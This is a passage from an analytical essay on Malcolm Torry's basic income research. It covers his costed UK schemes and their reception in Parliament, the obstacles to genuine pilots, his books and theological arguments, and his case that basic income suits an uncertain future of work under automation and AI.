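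Hinds also argued that the more a government adjusts a basic income to protect poor people, for instance by keeping means-tested benefits, the closer it comes to Universal Credit. This argument applies to scheme B, but Torry counts the retained benefits as an advantage, especially for disabled people. In his later figures for the 2018 scheme, disabled people gained about £850 a year on average, but nearly 10% of them lost more than 5% of their individual income.

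Soon after the debate, the Citizen's Income Trust called it "fair and well-informed, with one or two exceptions" and explained the difference between the schemes. By 2019 Torry was describing it as a low point for the integrity of British parliamentary democracy. In the meantime the trustees had decided to stop publishing results on infeasible schemes. He regrets the decision as unscientific, since researchers ought to publish negative results, but says he can't see what else the trustees could have done.

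They could have put the verdict on each scheme beside its figures and briefed friendly MPs before debates. If a research group publishes only its successes, readers cannot tell how many schemes failed, or how small a change would make a successful one fail. Torry has not kept strictly to publishing only successes. The 2019 paper includes a variant that cost £4.32 billion, more than twice his limit, and the simplest 2022 scheme misses two of his tests.

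The Commons Work and Pensions Committee held a hearing on basic income at the University of Birmingham on 12 January 2017. Torry, Martinelli and Reed had applied to give evidence, but the committee invited none of them. It invited Annie Miller, the trust's chair, who was surprised because she had not applied. She estimates the cost of schemes from the national accounts. Another of the seven witnesses, Louise Haagh of BIEN, cited Torry's finding that a basic rate of 23% could be enough, but nobody there could answer detailed questions about the modelling.

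The committee published its report that April. Its chair concluded that a basic income would "either require unthinkable tax rises or fail to deliver its objectives of simplification" and a guaranteed standard of living. According to BIEN, the committee urged the next government "not to expend any energy on it". Torry blames the choice of witnesses and says such failures bring Parliament into disrepute.

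The committee took evidence on cost poorly, but better witnesses might not have changed its verdict. Martinelli and Reed had results that would have supported it, and so, to a large extent, did Torry. His scheme C needed a tax rise that he too thought impossible, and his affordable schemes keep means testing and pay too little to live on. He differs from the committee mainly in thinking that a small basic income would still be worth having. One of its members, the Labour MP Karen Buck, and one of its witnesses, Declan Gaffney, recommended a small one in an article soon afterwards. Torry later sent the committee written evidence on BIEN's behalf, but it again rejected the idea as "extremely expensive" in a report on the future of work, according to the Big Issue.

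### Why there has been no true pilot

A pilot could measure effects that a static model cannot, including whether people work less. Torry says that no developed country has held one, because he strictly defines a pilot as a trial of something that a government could go on to do nationally, including the tax and benefit changes. At the trust's 2018 event, people working on pilots described those changes as the obstacle. The pilots in Namibia and India avoided it because there was not much of a tax and benefit system to alter.

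By this definition, the best-known trials in rich countries do not count. Finland paid unconditional benefits to 2,000 unemployed people, not to a whole community. Ontario's payments were means-tested and went to households.

In 2019 Torry costed the closest thing to a genuine basic income trial that he thought possible at the time. Everyone over 16 in one community would receive the payments in the £70 scheme and lose their tax-free allowance, while tax rates stayed the same. This would cost about £88 million a year for 100,000 people. Nationally, the same arrangement would cost £56.6 billion, and even the richest tenth of households would gain about 4% on average. The trial's results would be too favourable, because almost nobody in it would be paying for the scheme.

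His simplest 2022 scheme was partly an attempt to solve this. It needs no change in tax rates, and the tax office could remove the allowance for one community by giving everyone there a different tax code. Employers would have to use each worker's postcode to decide whether to apply the code and a matching change to National Insurance. The organisers would also need a list of all residents and their bank details, which Britain does not have. Because the trial would copy a real scheme, it would also reproduce the losses, which affect about one in sixteen low-income households in the national simulation. Few councils would want to volunteer their residents for a trial with such losses. Torry is not surprised that ministers do not want to take on the legislation, and in 2025 he told Jacobsen that researchers would have to settle for "proxy" pilots, none of which had yet taken place.

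## The basic income books and his view of automation

Torry first wrote about basic income in a pamphlet, *A Loaf of the Parish Bread*. Much later, between 2013 and 2024, he wrote or edited eleven books on the subject, not counting a second edition. In them he first considered whether a basic income would be a good idea, then whether Britain could introduce one, and later gave more space to the idea's history and definition.

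### From a good idea to a feasible one

Torry (2018) writes in *LSE Festival Beveridge 2.0 Preview* that by 2011 nobody had published a general introduction to basic income for twenty years, so he wrote *Money for Everyone* (2013). In it, he compares Britain's existing benefits with a basic income on administration, work incentives, household structure, efficiency and dignity. The last chapter is about social problems that a basic income would not solve.

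In an article on the book, Torry describes several ways of arguing for the policy. One is a thought experiment about a country with no taxes or benefits. Its government would have to work out people's incomes to tax them, but Torry thinks it would not do a second calculation to decide how much to give each person. He concludes that Britain means-tests benefits only because they developed separately from taxes. The experiment shows that the second calculation is unnecessary, but a country starting afresh might still choose it to give poor people more.

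Torry also compared past British benefit reforms. Those that succeeded were generally for particular groups and did not reduce the number of civil servants, while those that failed would have covered everyone and needed fewer officials, as a basic income would. He therefore preferred to introduce a basic income one group at a time, starting with children through a larger Child Benefit, followed by pensioners, young adults, older workers and finally everyone else of working age. The schemes he costed later mostly used the approach he had thought less promising, a small payment introduced for all adults at the same time.

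Torry put the book's costings in an online appendix because he expected them to go out of date faster than the text. By 2018 he thought he had been wrong, because the debate had moved on while the figures had hardly changed. The weekly payment was much the same, at £71 for adults aged 25 to 64 in the 2013 appendix and £65 or £70 in later schemes. But the 2013 scheme would have replaced means-tested benefits that he later decided to keep.

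The older design caused political trouble before the 2015 election. The Green Party had voted to promise a basic income, and intended to pay each adult £72 a week. Torry (2018) recounts in *Some Lessons from the Recent UK Debate about Universal Basic Income* that the party's leader, Natalie Bennett, could not explain the details in a television interview. The Guardian's political editor, Patrick Wintour, then noticed that the plan resembled the trust's old scheme, and wrote that the trust had said it would make poor families poorer. The trust had not commented on the Greens' scheme, but Torry accepts that Wintour's conclusion was correct.

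*101 Reasons for a Citizen's Income* (2015) was a shorter introduction that gave each reason one page. John Macnicol, a visiting professor at the LSE, reviewed it warmly for the Citizen's Basic Income Trust, which Torry directed. But he questioned how long new arrivals would have to live in Britain before they qualified, and he raised the problem of undeclared work, such as cutting a neighbour's hedge for £50 in cash that neither person reports. A basic income would remove one reason to hide the money, since extra earnings would not reduce the payment. However, Torry's schemes also cut or abolish the tax-free allowance, so many people with small earnings would have tax to avoid for the first time.

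In *The Feasibility of Citizen's Income* (2016), Torry distinguishes seven kinds of feasibility:

- **Fiscal:** the government can pay for the scheme, which for Torry means by rearranging existing taxes and benefits.
- **Household financial:** no household suffers a loss it cannot sustain, and poor households in particular are protected.
- **Psychological:** people can understand the idea and see that it would do some good.
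- **Administrative:** the state can pay the money reliably and manage the change from the old system.
- **Behavioural:** people respond to the payment in ways that allow the scheme to keep working, for instance by staying in employment.
- **Political:** the idea fits the ideologies of the parties whose support it needs.
- **Policy process:** ministers, officials and Parliament can take the proposal all the way to implementation.

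He concluded that some schemes and methods of implementation could satisfy all of these conditions, but the evidence is uneven. Simulations can test the two financial conditions, though none of his schemes quite meets the standard he set in 2018, that no low-income household should suffer a net loss. On behaviour, he told Jacobsen that employment rose in the second year of the Finnish experiment. Everyone in it was unemployed at the start, so the result is weak evidence of how workers would react to a higher tax rate.

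Torry's later remarks weaken the claim about the policy process. In 2013 he said that every mainstream ideology offers reasons for a basic income. The New Right likes its effect on enterprise, for example, and social democrats like the redistribution. By 2025 he also saw this breadth as a weakness, because once one party adopts the idea, its rivals will attack it. A scheme would need support across several parliaments, and he thought a developed country was unlikely to introduce one soon. He suggested that an Indian state might move faster, since India has a comprehensive database of its citizens.

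When Policy Press asked for a new edition of *Money for Everyone*, Torry found that he had to rewrite all of it, and it became *Why We Need a Citizen's Basic Income* (2018). He added chapters on feasibility, objections and implementation. He based the implementation chapter on a report he had written for a consultation by the Institute of Chartered Accountants. He also moved the simulation results into the book. To make room, he dropped a long history of British benefits and a detailed discussion of citizenship. Of his own books, Torry recommends this one to newcomers.

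### History and definitions

*The Palgrave International Handbook of Basic Income* (2019), which Torry edited, has more than fifty authors from five continents. In 2022 the publisher told him the book had reached 40,000 downloads and asked for a second edition. Almost every chapter he kept needed heavy revision or a complete rewrite, and he added new ones on American cash experiments, the problems with pilots, health, post-conflict peacekeeping and public opinion.

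He also wrote *A Modern Guide to Citizen's Basic Income* (2020), which takes a multidisciplinary approach, and *Basic Income: A History* (2021). The history covers the late eighteenth century to the present and includes related kinds of income, which Torry insists on distinguishing from basic income.

In 1795 magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire began topping up labourers' wages to a minimum that depended on family size and the price of bread. In the journal Renewal in 2017, Frederick Pitts, Lorena Lombardozzi and Neil Warner treated this as an early kind of basic income and a warning about its effect on wages. Torry replies that it was a means-tested minimum income guarantee. Suppose the minimum is £100 and a worker who earns £70 receives a £30 supplement. If the employer cuts the wage to £60, the supplement rises to £40 and the worker loses nothing. With a basic income of £30, the worker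 would lose £10 from the same cut and so have a reason to resist it. Torry is right about this difference, but a basic income could still affect wages. He told Jacobsen that pay might fall in enjoyable jobs and rise in unpleasant ones, and that nobody can know without a large trial.

A negative income tax is more similar to a basic income. The government taxes earnings above a threshold and pays people who earn less a share of the shortfall. With a basic income of £70 a week and a 35% tax on all earnings, someone who earns £100 keeps £65 of it and has £135 in total. Under a negative income tax with a £200 threshold and the same rate, that person receives £35, which is 35% of the £100 shortfall, and also has £135.

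Torry objects that the system would be impossible to administer, because someone with two jobs and some self-employed income would need a new calculation whenever any of these changed. That seems too strong, since Universal Credit already recalculates payments monthly from employers' payroll reports. But a basic income would certainly be simpler to pay.

*Basic Income—What, Why, and How?* (2022) covers points on which researchers disagree, including the right amount, the value of pilots and the relationship with capitalism. In the chapter *‘Unconditional’ and ‘universal’*, Torry (2022) separates conditions that people cannot affect from those they have affected. This helps explain how he can call a payment unconditional when it varies with age, since nobody can change their age to get more.

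Torry then published *A Research Agenda for Basic Income* in 2023 and *Unconditional* in 2024. According to Rataj (2025) in *Book Review*, Torry describes *Unconditional* as the last social policy book he planned to write. In it, he proposes replacing neoliberalism with a whole social policy regime based on unconditionality. Rataj admires the book's practical examples but finds it repetitive at times, because Torry wrote each chapter to stand alone and some cover similar issues.

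Torry's examples include free healthcare and education, though in 2025 he drew a distinction that weakens them as evidence for a basic income. The National Health Service gives everyone unconditional access and then treats them according to need, while a basic income gives everyone the same amount. The popularity of free healthcare therefore does not show that equal payments suit people with unequal needs. Torry himself uses the distinction to reject the idea that a basic income could replace public healthcare, a suggestion he associates mainly with the United States.

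### The Christian argument

Torry, in *Citizen's Basic Income*, a 2016 book with the subtitle *A Christian Social Policy*, gives Christians reasons of their own to support the policy. After an introduction, he sets these out in nineteen short chapters, most of them built on a biblical or theological theme. The central argument is that a basic income is "an act of grace". It goes roughly like this:

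1. God's grace is unconditional, and God does not withdraw it.
2. Christians should want social institutions to reflect the way God treats people.
3. Means-tested benefits impose conditions and shrink as income rises, while a basic income does neither.
4. Christians therefore have a reason to prefer a basic income.

Christians of most traditions would accept the first premise in some form, and the third is true by definition. The second is harder to apply because grace takes nothing from anyone else, while a government has to tax some people to pay others. Unconditional love also doesn't require equal payments. Parents who love their children equally may still spend more on the one who is ill. A Christian could accept everything Torry believes about grace and still conclude that the state should give more to those in greater need. Opponents can also cite the rule in 2 Thessalonians that anyone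 unwilling to work should not eat.

Peter Selby, a former Bishop of Worcester, praised the book in the Church Times as accessible and passionate, but found some of its arguments more persuasive than others (Selby, 2016, *Case for a ‘benefit’ that would go to all*). He noted that the chapter on paying for a basic income is really about changing attitudes to taxation and does not settle what makes a tax system just. He thought fewer arguments would have left room for hard questions like that.

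Simon Lee was more critical in *Citizen’s Basic Income*, a November 2017 review for Green Christian. He liked the close reading of the creation stories, from which Torry argues that God made the world abundant and intended a just distribution of its goods. But he thought the looser comparisons, including the one with grace, sometimes forced the material to fit. He also found little support for Torry's claim that Jesus "would have been comfortable with a fair income tax" to fund a basic income. Lee found none of the theological arguments especially persuasive alone, but thought that together they made a reasonable case. He considered the appendices on actual schemes the best part of the book.

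Lee is right about the tax chapter, and the biblical law Torry uses there raises another problem. The tithes in Deuteronomy helped people without land, so they are closer to a targeted benefit than to an equal payment for all. The book also suggests raising money by taxing financial transactions, although Torry's feasibility research excludes new taxes.

When Jacobsen asked in 2025 what religion could bring to the debate, Torry repeated the argument from grace and added that other traditions have similar ideas. He did not address the reviewers' question about tax. The argument works best as an answer to Christians who object to giving people something for nothing, since they believe that they themselves have received God's grace without earning it.

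### The argument from uncertainty

Torry's secular argument about work developed from one of the criteria he used in 2013, that a benefits system should suit today's labour market and still work as that market changes. Some people predict that machines will destroy vast numbers of jobs, while others expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as they have before. Torry says nobody knows which will happen. Most benefits systems are designed for a particular kind of job market and work badly if it changes. A basic income does not depend on assumptions about people's work, so he thinks it is the best choice when the future of work is unknown.

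Torry makes this case in *State handouts for everyone?*, published in the Irish online newspaper The Journal in November 2016, by comparing the working lives of three generations of his family. His grandfather spent his whole working life at one engineering firm, his father had a handful of public sector jobs, and his children had already combined agency work, self-employment and part-time jobs. He applies the same reasoning to families, which also no longer follow one pattern.

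Torry's article gives equal space to the prediction that automation will destroy many jobs and the prediction that little will change, but its headline and subheadings give a different impression. The headline includes the words "Computerisation and automation will destroy vast numbers of jobs", which Torry uses in the article to describe other people's predictions. One subheading reads "Robots will eventually do all our jobs", a claim Torry does not make.

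An unsigned editorial for the Citizen's Basic Income Trust develops the argument with more evidence. It dates from about 2018, since it cites a draft of the World Bank's 2019 report on the future of work. Torry edited the Trust's newsletter then and probably wrote the editorial, as the reasoning is very close to his. It cites American research in which one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in employment by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. For a less pessimistic view, it quotes the economist Barry Eichengreen, who expects machines to change lawyers' jobs without abolishing them. A machine can search for precedents, but a client facing a messy divorce still needs advice from someone who understands her.

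The editorial warns campaigners to "hesitate" before saying that technology will destroy jobs and so make a basic income necessary. It recommends arguing instead that work is becoming more varied and fragmented and that means-tested benefits will not be able to cope. This argument is safer than predicting mass unemployment, but it is still a forecast. The editorial also goes too far in calling a basic income the "only viable response" without comparing it with better unemployment insurance or a more responsive means test.

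In 2025 Jacobsen asked Torry about artificial intelligence as well as automation, and Torry again answered, "we do not know". He said that steam trains had put horses and their owners out of work but created many railway jobs. His youngest son works on AI and software for climate modelling, a job that did not exist fifteen years earlier. Torry predicted only turbulence, and he recommended a basic income as a stable layer of income to help people through it. He added that it would never be enough to live on, and said it was "utopian" to hope otherwise.

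### If most jobs disappeared

The argument is fairly strong for turbulence. An agency worker might have three weeks of work, a fortnight without any, and then another short contract. A basic income would arrive every week without a new claim or a change in the amount. Martinelli (2019) makes a similar case in *Basic Income, Automation, and Labour Market Change*, a report for the University of Bath from a project funded by Google DeepMind. He points out that people who move between short jobs may never pay enough contributions to qualify for social insurance. He calls basic income "minimally presumptuous" because it can accommodate any pattern of employment. Universal Credit is also meant to adjust automatically to changing earnings, though he notes that the timing of wage payments causes problems in practice.

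Martinelli's survey of forecasts also supports Torry's refusal to choose between them. One well-known study estimated that computers could take over 47% of jobs, while another put only 9% at high risk. The estimates differ mainly because the first study classified whole occupations and the second looked at the separate tasks within them. A job may survive with different duties even if some of its tasks can be automated.

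Torry's argument fails in the case of mass unemployment. He neither predicts it nor rules it out, but he recommends basic income as suited to any future, so it should work in that one too. His £70 a week comes to £3,640 a year, and someone who lost a £25,000 job would depend on means-tested benefits for the rest of their income. Torry's schemes keep those benefits, which by his own account are badly suited to a changing job market.

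Funding is a bigger problem. Torry often insists on distinguishing a basic income, which is only the payment, from a basic income scheme, which also includes the amount and how it is funded. His schemes depend heavily on the job market, even though the payment itself does not, because they are funded through income tax and National Insurance. If total wages fell by half, revenue from these taxes would fall by roughly half too, just when more people needed help. Martinelli finds the same problem across Europe, where the countries most exposed to automation tend to be those least able to pay for a basic income, and automation could weaken their finances further.

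Torry's claim that a basic income will "never" be enough to live on is also hard to reconcile with his uncertainty. He says his research shows this, but that research covers Britain's existing economy, under rules that exclude new taxes. If machines did most of the work and produced much more, a government could tax their owners and might be able to pay far more than £70. Torry told Jacobsen that income was already shifting from labour to the owners of capital, including large technology firms. He suggested that creating a limited amount of new money could help fund a basic income, but only temporarily because of the risk of inflation.

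Martinelli considers mass unemployment the strongest justification for a basic income, though in 2019 he thought such unemployment was a very distant prospect. He expects that a modest payment, the most realistic kind, would hardly solve labour market problems. If the problem is adjusting to new kinds of work, he thinks training, stronger labour market institutions and better taxation of companies might do more, with or without a basic income. He also does not find that the threat of automation creates much support for a basic income. In a 2016 survey of about 44,000 people in 23 countries, unemployed and temporary workers were more likely than permanent employees to favour the idea, but the risk of automation had little independent effect.

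British ministers have since begun to discuss the subject. In early 2026 the investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times that the government would have to think about how to "soft-land those industries that go away", with "some sort of UBI" and lifelong learning. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional just got more* that Stockwood had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it. Such a tax would make the funding less dependent on wages, which Torry's schemes cannot do. But if only workers displaced by AI received the payment, Torry would not call it a basic income. Eastern Eye (2026) reported that the government had discussed the idea but not adopted it.

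Rogelberg also interviewed the economist Ioana Marinescu, whose reasoning is close to Torry's. She thinks an unconditional payment is practical partly because nobody knows how many people will lose their jobs to AI, or for how long. She also worries that those who profit from AI will refuse to share the gains once they know they have won. This is a reason, missing from Torry's argument, to agree on the funding early, while the winners are still unknown.

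The government's plans for young people have since gone in another direction. In *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, Lee reported in November 2026 that the government had backed former minister Alan Milburn's review of the benefits system. The review proposes a Youth Allowance with obligations and an income floor that remains means-tested.
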